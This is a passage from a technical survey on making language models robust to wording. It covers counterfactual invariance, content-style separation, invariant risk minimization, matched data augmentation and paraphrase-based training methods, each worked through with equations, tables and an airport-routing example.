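In the regression, it is obvious what the model should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a definition for text in general. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the response, such as whether the traveller sounds hurried. Let $X(z)$ be the instruction as it would have read if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

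$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

except on a set of cases with probability zero. This is a requirement of consistency, applied to one request at a time, and it does not include sensitivity.

An ideal paraphrase is such a counterfactual version of a request. Most datasets have only one version of each request, and Veitch and colleagues asked what developers can check in that case, using a single dataset rather than the several that invariant risk minimization compares. The answer depends on how the data came about. In *causal* data, the text determines the label, as when people read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. In *anti-causal* data, the label determines the text, as when a customer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Instruction data are causal if a clerk answers travellers' questions, and anti-causal if an airport employee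 writes questions to which the answer is "take the train".

In anti-causal data, a counterfactually invariant model's predictions must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same correct response. In causal data where $Z$ and the response are related only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall. (Causal data can also call for the first condition, if the correlation arises from the way someone selected the examples.)

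Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. The regression above is anti-causal, because $y$ causes both features. The model we want, $0.5m$, meets the first condition, since $m$ is independent of style given $y$. But its predictions are correlated with style over the whole original dataset, because both are correlated with $y$. Removing that correlation would require $0.8a + b = 0$, and the best weights under this constraint are 0.265 on meaning and −0.212 on style. The model would still depend on style, but in the opposite direction, and its error on the original data would be 0.90.

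Veitch and colleagues observed something similar when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on product reviews. In one anti-causal dataset, a penalty for the wrong condition made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. In another test, they added a meaningless suffix correlated with the rating to the words "the" and "a". Changing the suffixes altered 1.4% of the predicted labels with the right penalty and at best 2.8% with the wrong one.

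Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model recommends the train when a message either mentions a boarding flight or has an even number of characters, but not both. If half of the messages that mention a flight and half of those that don't have an even number of characters, the model recommends the train for half of each group, so the recommendation is statistically independent of the flight. But adding the flight to any message without changing whether its length is even or odd reverses the recommendation. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a two-coin version of this example and prove that, for yes/no predictions, no set of independence conditions limits how often a change of $Z$ changes the prediction.

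Training on paraphrases avoids this gap because it tests invariance on individual requests rather than on averages over many requests. It tests invariance only to the changes that the paraphrases make.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that $Z$ affects. If style affects every word of an instruction, only constant functions are left. However, "almost all" refers to models whose probabilities have no special structure, and language has a great deal of it. For example, "fastest" and "quickest" mean the same thing because English speakers use them that way. The theorem is a good reason not to expect exact invariance from observational data, but it does not show that invariance is impossible for text.

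### A theorem about content and style

There is also a positive result. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that a model can learn to separate the two from altered copies alone, without any labels. They assume that some process turns hidden variables into an observation $x$. The hidden variables consist of content $c$, which alteration leaves alone, and style $s$, which it may change. The altered copy $\tilde x$ comes from the same process with the same $c$ and a new $s$. The model is a function $g$ that turns an observation into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables, and training minimizes

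$$E\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

The first term is a consistency penalty. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they are spread out evenly and as low as possible when they are all the same. It therefore rules out the constant solution. The theorem states that any smooth $g$ that minimizes this objective captures the content completely, up to a reversible relabeling, and does not depend on style. It requires that:

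- the content is exactly the same in the original and the altered copy;
- every style variable changes in some of the copies, and its new values cover at least a small range around the old one;
- each observation corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style, and the process is smooth in both directions;
- the hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of content and style can occur.

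The proof first shows that some function of content alone reaches the minimum, with perfect agreement between copies and evenly distributed outputs, which have maximum entropy. Every other minimizer must therefore have both properties. It cannot depend on style anywhere, because some alteration would change the style there and make the copies disagree. It also cannot lose any of the content, because its outputs would then fall short of maximum entropy.

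Style may depend on content, as when people write more curtly in emergencies. In a simulation with such a dependence, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the content almost perfectly from the learned numbers ($R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is perfect) and the style quite well (0.80). This is consistent with the theorem because content itself carries information about style. Finding traces of style inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to separate style from content.

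The theorem does not apply directly to the augmented loss, which uses correct responses instead of entropy to rule out constant solutions. A model trained on this loss needs to keep only the content that affects the response. But the argument against depending on style is much the same, so it still matters how well paraphrases fit the theorem's assumptions.

### Whether real paraphrases fit

Paraphrases do not always keep the original meaning, as Kunievsky and Evans's raters found. In Li and colleagues' robot study, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases, or 32%, changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. That is one person's judgment, and probably a strict one, but it suggests that automatic checks miss many changes in meaning.

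In the theorem, content means whatever the alterations leave unchanged. If a paraphrasing program often drops the word "cheapest", price counts as style, and training teaches the model to ignore it. A paraphrase that changes the request but keeps the old response is an error in the data. If one paraphrase in ten reverses the meaning feature in the regression while $y$ stays the same, the weight on meaning falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and more data of this kind won't correct it.

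Yang and colleagues prove that the augmented loss has a lasting bias of this sort, and that a consistency penalty of the right strength avoids it, because the penalty never pairs an altered input with the old answer. But the penalty can make results worse if its strength is wrong. When they applied ten transformations in a row to each picture, making some hard to recognize, the classifier with the penalty did worse than the one without (69.0% against 69.7%).

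Strictly speaking, the third and fourth assumptions fail for text. Words are discrete, not continuous, although von Kügelgen and colleagues believe their results hold more broadly. Ambiguity is a more serious problem. If two travellers can write the same sentence and want different things, the sentence does not correspond to a single content, and no function of the sentence alone can recover what each wants.

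The remaining requirement is that every style feature varies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show what can happen when some do not, using computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. After training with color distortion alone, a simple classifier could identify the kind of object from the learned representation with a score of 0.42 out of 1. With small crops alone, the score was 0.14, the same as guessing. With both together, it was 1.00. Each alteration on its own left some other feature unchanged, and the model used that feature instead of the object's shape. Paraphrases that replace words but keep the sentence structure could similarly let a model rely on that structure, since Shaib and colleagues' models readily learned to use sentence patterns.

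Training on some kinds of variation can also help with others. Li and colleagues' training paraphrases replaced words and restructured sentences, but contained no deliberate typos or odd capitalization. Before this training, typos and capitalization lowered the policy's success rate by 28.8 percentage points. Afterwards they lowered it by 6.8 points. This was the largest remaining loss for any type of rewording, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of types tested. Polite phrasings, which were also missing from the training data, no longer caused any measurable loss. Language models from a single company wrote all of these paraphrases, including those held out for testing. Training would therefore treat any stylistic habit that those models never vary as part of the content, and the test could not reveal this.

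## Invariant risk minimization and phrasing styles as environments

Paraphrases protect a model only against the shortcuts they vary, so developers have to guess which features the model might wrongly rely on. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for finding shortcuts that nobody has identified. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from several *environments*, meaning subsets that share a task but differ in the strength of their spurious correlations. In their example, cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. This difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow.

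Datasets often lose this information. The handwritten digits in the MNIST image dataset came from different writers, but its creators shuffled them so that the training and test data would contain similar mixes of writers. After shuffling, nobody can tell which patterns hold for every writer.

### The two-level problem and its shortcut

The airport regression, with its meaning feature $m$ and its style feature $s$ (the mention of a boarding flight), shows how IRM uses environments. Suppose that half of the examples come from each of two terminals, and that style equals $y$ in 95% of them at Terminal 1 and 85% at Terminal 2, which keeps the overall figure at 90%. Fitting a separate model at each terminal gives these weights:

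| Data and features | Weight on meaning | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1, both features | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Terminal 2, both features | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Either terminal, meaning only | 0.50 | none |

If the model uses both features, no single pair of weights is best at both terminals, but the same weight is best at both if it uses only meaning.

IRM makes this a requirement. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an instruction into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a response. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

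$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. Checking a candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment. For the usual losses, the constraints mean that examples with the same features must have the same average correct response in every environment where those features occur.

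Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and the classifier is just a number $w$ that multiplies it, fixed at 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero there. IRMv1 therefore penalizes the squared derivative:

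$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

In the regression, ordinary training on the pooled data still gives weights of 0.265 and 0.588. Multiplying these predictions by 1.04 would lower the loss at Terminal 1, and multiplying them by 0.96 would lower it at Terminal 2, so these weights incur a penalty. Only two linear models have no penalty. One is $0.5m$, which ignores style, and the other always predicts 0 and has a higher loss.

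The penalty has to be strong, however. The squared derivatives for the pooled solution add up to 0.006, whereas switching to $0.5m$ raises the summed loss by 0.47, so the pooled solution has the lower total until $\lambda$ exceeds about 77. If the terminals differed by 5 percentage points instead of 10, $\lambda$ would have to be four times as large.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a version of MNIST with color added as a shortcut. They labeled images of digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label 75% of the time. They colored each image red or green. The color matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

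| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary model relied mainly on color. IRMv1 came within about six points of a model trained without color, although it was given no label marking color as the shortcut.

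Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, to get this result, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which developers would not normally know. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But the run that looked best on the training environments did worse in the test environment than a model that always predicts zero.

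### Which groups could serve as environments

For instructions, phrasing corresponds to color and intent to the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that groups of people could serve as environments, and an airport could group its users by terminal, age or native language. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) treats a question's context as the environment, including the persona, academic discipline, framing and language. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, adds that nobody knows in advance which environments are admissible.

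Making each phrasing style its own environment can defeat the purpose. Suppose the airport puts every message that mentions a boarding flight in one environment and all the others in a second. A request whose meaning is completely unclear then calls for the train 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second, so predicting from meaning alone violates IRM's constraint. Predicting from meaning and style together satisfies it, but only because the constraint compares messages with the same features across environments, and no message has the same style as one in the other environment. IRM would therefore keep the shortcut of relying on style.

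Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance one is looking for. Splitting at random doesn't help either, because the resulting environments are all alike. The airport needs groups of travellers that each use both styles, but with style predicting the answer more strongly in some groups than in others.

Unlike such groups, paraphrase pairs show which individual inputs deserve the same response. From the two terminals, a model can learn only that mentioning a flight is a less reliable clue at one than at the other. A pair of messages with and without the flight, both answered "take the train", directly rules out the shortcut for that request. Pairs also work if the shortcut is equally strong everywhere. If style equalled $y$ in 90% of the examples at both terminals, the pooled solution would have no IRM penalty, but paraphrases could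 still remove the correlation.

However, someone has to decide what the pairs vary. Arjovsky and colleagues describe data augmentation as a way to enforce known invariances and IRM as a way to discover unknown ones. Pairs can vary more than phrasing. *Position* (2026) proposes training on paraphrases and on matched inputs that differ in the user's background, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses prompts that differ only in demographic wording.

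In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) combined environments with matched examples. They had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of reasoning problems and write a version of each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The versions require the same reasoning but ask about different things, so they aren't paraphrases. Because the problems are matched across domains, a difference in their logic can't be the reason two domains call for different updates to the model.

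During training, the method multiplies the update to each parameter by $e^{-V/2}$, where $V$ is the variance of the updates computed from the four versions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way correctly answered 79.4% of the problems in an unfamiliar benchmark, compared with 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The formula probably doesn't explain this gain unless Cheng and colleagues rescaled the gradients, a step that their published algorithm does not include. The factor falls below 0.9 only if $V$ exceeds 0.2, and the gradients for single parameters of a large model are normally far too small for that.

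### How many environments IRM needs

The regression had one spurious feature, and two terminals were enough to expose it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this result for linear models. It assumes that some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ spurious features have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. With more than $d_e$ environments, and under mild conditions, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores all the spurious features. With $d_e$ or fewer, it uses some of them.

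The reason is that differences in unstable features can cancel out. Suppose two style features, mentions of a flight and exclamation marks, are spurious and equally noisy. At Terminal 1, the right answer shifts the first by 2 units on average and the second by 1. At Terminal 2, the shifts are 1 and 2. Neither feature is stable, but their sum shifts by 3 at both terminals, so IRM treats the sum as genuine. A third terminal with shifts of 2 and 2 would show that the sum is unstable too, because it shifts by 4 there.

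Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a model that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the best model that uses none. This is a problem for instruction following, because people can vary their phrasing in far more ways than a developer is likely to have user groups.

For nonlinear models, having more environments than spurious features is not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the genuine features within the regions of spurious-feature space that the training environments occupy. Everywhere else it uses all the features, just like a model from ordinary training. Hardly any training examples lie outside those regions, so the penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. But if a new environment is far enough from the training environments,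 nearly all of its examples lie outside those regions. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, the model can be wrong about 97% of the time.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and that the penalty can barely detect it, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn rather contrived exceptions to become such a model. Developers could rule it out by collecting environments that nearly cover the possible ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do about as well as invariant risk minimization in that case.

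### When IRM does worse than ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that doesn't depend on the number of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two features, digit and color, each either +1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time. The color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives each method's prediction when the digit feature is +1, and half its squared loss in the test environment. The last row shows IRMv1 in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty.

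| Method | Prediction if color agrees | Prediction if color disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

With all three methods, the predicted label follows the digit, so their accuracy is the same. But color affects confidence even more with IRMv1 than with ordinary training, and strengthening the penalty makes this worse.

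This happens because IRMv1 replaces the full constraint with a single multiplier, so it checks only whether scaling all predictions up or down would help. With predictions of 0.96 and 0.29, scaling doesn't help at any strength of the color correlation because the errors in the two cases balance out, so adding environments doesn't reveal the problem. Exact IRM rejects these predictions because when digit and color disagree, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other.

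With neural networks and colored images, IRMv1 and ordinary training performed about equally in this setting. Kamath and colleagues also found that strict versions of IRM are fragile. In another example with three environments, they shifted the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, which random sampling could easily do. Under an infinite penalty, the best solution was then to always predict zero.

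### IRM on text

Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless got good results with IRMv1 on text, in conditions that suit it. In one experiment, they inserted "pine" or "ash" before common words such as "the" in movie descriptions. The inserted word matched the genre, thriller or romance, in 70% of the descriptions in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always matched the wrong genre in the test. They also changed 20% of the training labels at random, which made the genuine signal less reliable. The model classified 14.7% of the test descriptions correctly after ordinary training and 72.8% after training with IRMv1.

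They tried three ways of creating a shortcut on each of three datasets. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, instead of inserting a word, they selected examples so that, for instance, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones. When the shortcut reversed, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. Its advantage generally grew with the difference between the two environments, and it had no advantage when they were identical.

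The results for the hidden common cause are less certain than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested several levels of label noise while choosing the strength of the penalty. In those tests, ordinary training beat the best version of IRMv1 by 1 to 3 points on all three datasets when there was a common cause, although the paper states that IRMv1 always won.

Grunenwald and colleagues then turned to shortcuts that already occur in text. In a collection of 397,000 short biographies, gender is correlated with profession. They picked ten pairs of professions and resampled the biographies so that the typical gender went with the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the association, average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRMv1. IRMv1 helped with every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very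 similar, it raised accuracy only from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

Movie reviews were harder. The researchers replaced actors' names in 5% of the training reviews, usually putting Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Such names carry some meaning because a language model already associates them with certain films and opinions. The next table gives test accuracy with a strong penalty ($\lambda = 100$).

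| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor fits the opinion | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the opinion | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRMv1 relied less on the actor's name but lost four points of accuracy on unchanged reviews. Its performance also looks more even than it was, because opposite effects on negative and positive reviews partly cancel in the average. The misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive ones by 5.1, so for positive reviews the model had learned the link between name and sentiment in reverse. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 10$) raised overall accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5% but left most of the dependence on names in place.

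Phrasing often carries meaning in the same way. A traveller who mentions that their flight is boarding probably cares more about speed than one who doesn't, so a penalty that completely suppresses the phrase would also remove some evidence of intent.

Two features of the study made the problem easier for IRMv1. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder, a small language model called DistilBERT, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which left little room for the contrived exceptions in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear theorem. They also constructed the environments themselves and varied essentially one shortcut between them, so two environments could be enough. They cite less encouraging results with naturally occurring groups. In one earlier benchmark, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In another study, its benefits were limited when the environments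 were genres of text, and greater when the environments were constructed to differ in a known bias. Lopez-Paz also considers the evidence for IRM over ordinary training limited.

### Rewriting notes in another caregiver's style

If developers know which feature is the shortcut, they can vary it directly. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) did this with hospital notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis, but this stops working at another hospital. They created versions of each note as other caregivers might have written it and kept the label the same, which is paraphrase augmentation aimed at a single shortcut.

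If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a program that imitates the caregiver's notes may invent blood pressure readings for other patients. Feder and colleagues avoided this by matching patients with similar medications and laboratory results. They represented notes as lists of numbers and, for each patient, looked for a matched patient who had the same first caregiver but a different one at discharge. They then calculated the change from the matched patient's earlier note to the discharge summary and added it to the original patient's earlier note. The result was an estimate of the summary that the other caregiver would have written. A second version of the method asks a language model to rewrite a text in the style of matched examples.

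The researchers trained models on MIMIC-III, a database with over two million notes, and tested them on notes from other hospitals. Matched augmentation raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, compared with ordinary training. IRMv1, reweighting the examples, training for the worst-performing group, and an independence penalty like the one Veitch and colleagues used also helped, but less than matched augmentation. Asking a language model for additional examples without matching helped least. The methods ranked similarly on the task of dividing notes into sections.

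Feder and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, without IRM, on 1,755 restaurant reviews. They selected the reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with the overall rating in training but not in the test. The last column gives the accuracy in that case.

| Method | No added shortcut | Shortcut in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Unmatched augmentation | 80% | 62% |
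| Matched examples, simpler prompt | 84% | 70% |
| Feder and colleagues' full method | 84% | 75% |

Unmatched augmentation made the model worse in both columns. When a language model writes more reviews without guidance, nothing directs it to break the link between food and rating, and its writing patterns may add new correlations.

Reweighting needs no rewriting, but it uses the data inefficiently. Suppose the airport has 1,000 examples in which style equals $y$ 90% of the time. To make the two independent, reweighting must multiply the weight of the 100 exceptions by 5 and that of the other examples by 0.56. The exceptions then carry half the total weight, so by a standard rule of thumb the data are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted examples. If style equals $y$ 99% of the time, they are equivalent to about 40. Rewriting every message in both styles avoids this loss if the rewrites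 are accurate.

Feder and colleagues used artificial data, for which they knew the correct rewriting, to test how accurate rewriting has to be. Even when the rewriting made on average only about a fifth of the necessary change in style, augmentation did better than the alternatives under strong spurious correlations.

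## Paraphrase training in language models

A developer who trains a language model on paraphrases has to decide where to get them, how to check them and which loss to use. Most published experiments used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best, but developers of newer models face the same choices.

### Obtaining and checking the wordings

The first large experiments relied on people to write the instructions. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, recruited 36 contributors to write templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. They encouraged an open, creative style and collected 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template for spotting duplicate questions presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Wei, Bosma and colleagues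 (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets themselves. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, reused such a collection, creating paraphrases by swapping one template for another.

Generating paraphrases with a language model is cheaper, but the results need checking. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked models to change the wording but keep the meaning, and to paraphrase the question instead of answering it. They reported that 93% of the paraphrases were correct for Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and 95% for ChatGPT and GPT-4. At a 95% rate, if errors occur independently, ten rewordings of an instruction are all correct only about 60% of the time.

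In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword multiple-choice questions. Choi first removed questions that are hard to paraphrase safely, such as those with blanks, under ten words or over three sentences. Both models saw the options and the correct answer, which helps them keep the meaning but might add hints to the new wording.

Choi judged the quality of the paraphrases partly by how well Llama 3.1 8B answered them. On general knowledge, it got 78.5% of the originals right, 77.0% of Gemini's versions and 79.2% of Claude's. On math problems, the figures were 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%. Gemini may have damaged some of the math problems, or the Llama model may depend on their wording. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor substitute for having people compare the paraphrases with the originals.

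For the response, most methods copy the original one, so a paraphrase that changes the request becomes an error in the training data.

### More phrasings or more kinds of task

Webson and colleagues trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 39 datasets and tested it on kinds of task it had not been trained on. For each test dataset, they tried every available template and recorded the median accuracy and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores). They also trained versions with fewer templates per dataset or with more datasets.

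| Change in the training data | Test datasets where the median rose | Test datasets where the spread fell |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 templates per dataset | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.0 templates per dataset | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 datasets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 datasets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on more datasets always improved performance, but only adding templates tended to make the model less dependent on wording. The evidence that templates had this effect is weak. If they had no effect, the spread in accuracy across templates would still fall on at least seven of eleven datasets 27% of the time. Spread is also an imperfect measure of consistency. On one yes/no dataset, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a median accuracy of 53% and a spread of only 1.3 points across nine of ten templates, because it was close to guessing with all of them.

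The templates that Webson and colleagues added in the second row turn the original task into a different one, for example by asking for a question that fits a given answer. A model trained on them therefore learns that the same data can call for different responses, and they reduced the spread more often than not. However, a model can often identify the new task from the data it receives, without relying much on the instruction.

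Wei and colleagues got a different result for templates. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, generally performed better on new kinds of task as they raised the number of task types in training from one to seven, but adding templates for each dataset made almost no difference. Webson and colleagues suggest that their own templates helped more because they varied more in length and style. If so, a few distinct wordings of a sentence should help more than ten near-copies.

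Additional phrasings can also displace other training data. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of wordings per task in a training set of fixed size. Ten wordings gave better results than one, but 20 or 30 gave worse results than ten. With 100 training examples per task, going from ten wordings to 30 cuts the number of different inputs from ten to three or four. None of these studies directly compared adding phrasings with adding tasks while keeping the number of examples fixed. There is a strong case for adding tasks to improve performance on new tasks, and some evidence that adding phrasings does more for consistency.

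### Pulling equivalent instructions together

Models trained on varied templates were still sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024) had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for familiar benchmarks. Five models, including a successor of T0, scored 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points lower with these than with instructions from their training data.

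To reduce this gap, the researchers used a consistency penalty. They had GPT-4 paraphrase a sample of about 1,000 training tasks or examples, and compared the model's predictions under a reference wording $r$ and under each of the $N-1$ paraphrases. With $\hat y^{(j)}$ for the predicted distribution over the $j$-th token of the response, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq r}\sum_j KL\big(\hat y_i^{(j)} \,\|\, \hat y_r^{(j)}\big)$$

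where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary log loss on the reference wording. Because the penalty compares predictions token by token, it can detect a difference in word order that PPCL's averaging would miss. The researchers left the model's own parameters alone and trained only a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of artificial tokens in front of every instruction. The table gives accuracy on tasks from the BIG-bench collection with the students' instructions.

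| Training | Flan-T5 3B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| All parameters, paraphrases only | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| All parameters, with penalty | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| Soft prompt, paraphrases only | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt, with penalty | 53.7% | 46.6% |

Ordinary training on paraphrases made Flan-T5 much worse, but this is weak evidence against paraphrases. Its accuracy with familiar instructions also fell, from 56.1% to 48.2%, so retraining the whole model on a small dataset probably did the damage. A comparison with the same amount of training on the original wordings would have shown whether the paraphrases were responsible.

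The last two rows use the same data and trainable parameters, so they isolate the effect of the penalty. It added 1.6 points for Flan-T5 and 3.6 for Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of Llama. This differs from Sadrieh and Štefánik's finding that a penalty adds almost nothing to training on many templates. Yang and colleagues' theory may explain the difference, since it predicts that a penalty helps most when data are scarce.

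Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to more similar internal representations of equivalent instructions. In Flan-T5, the distance between the representations of new and familiar instructions fell by 4% to 7% in three groups of tasks. The distance rose slightly in the fourth group, although accuracy improved there too, so the results only partly support the explanation.

Yan and colleagues acted on the representations directly. Let $h$ be the model's activations at the last token for one combination of instruction, input and response, $h^+$ the activations after a paraphrase of the instruction, and $h_j^-$ those for other examples, called negatives. The *contrastive loss* is

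$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau = 0.05$. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 with the paraphrase and 0.8 with each of ten negatives. The loss is then 0.86. If the similarity with the negatives falls to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.02. The loss thus pulls paraphrases together and pushes negatives away, which rules out giving everything the same representation.

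The researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples, each with two wordings, and compared the result with ordinary training on the same data. They tested on ten datasets of familiar tasks, using instructions that were absent from training.

| Change to the test instruction | Ordinary training | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Misspelled words | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Substituted words | 63.1% | 67.5% |
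| Random string at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrase | 67.9% | 69.4% |

The method helped with every kind of change, even though the training wordings contained no deliberate misspellings or random strings. The smallest gain, 1.5 points, was on paraphrases. Gains also varied by task: 6.3 points for judging grammar, 5.4 for recognizing whether two sentences mean the same thing, and under 2 for sentiment and logical inference.

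The choice of negatives may explain this pattern. Yan and colleagues first tried examples from other tasks, but the model already represented these so differently that the loss soon provided little training signal. They therefore used negatives with the same instruction but a different input and response. This trains the model to tell inputs apart, which is useful for comparing two sentences whatever the instruction says.

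The contrastive loss does not train the model to tell instructions apart. It could be low even if the representation contained only the input and the response, because that representation would be identical for an original and its paraphrase and could still differ from every negative. Only the ordinary loss, which the researchers also kept, trains the model to use the instruction. Adding a negative that kept the traveller's situation but changed "fastest" to "cheapest" would make the contrastive loss do so too.

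### Having the model check itself

Zhao and colleagues trained in two stages. The first was paraphrase augmentation with the ordinary loss, using ten wordings and ten inputs for each of 700 tasks. The baseline used one wording and 100 inputs per task, so both had 70,000 examples. In the second stage, the model answered each input under all ten wordings and then graded its own answers. An answer got 0 if it was the wrong kind of thing (such as a number when the task called for a name), 1 if it was the right kind but incorrect, and 2 if it was correct. Training then penalized the model whenever it gave a lower-graded answer a higher probability than an answer graded 2.

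The test used 56 new tasks, each with ten paraphrases written by GPT-4. The table shows how often two answers to the same input agreed, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With paraphrases | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
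| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

With training sets of equal size, paraphrases raised agreement by 0.8 to 6.6 points. This is the clearest evidence that paraphrases help more than additional inputs with the original wording, at least up to a point. All four models' answers also moved closer to the reference answers, so the higher agreement did not come from repeating the same mistake more often.

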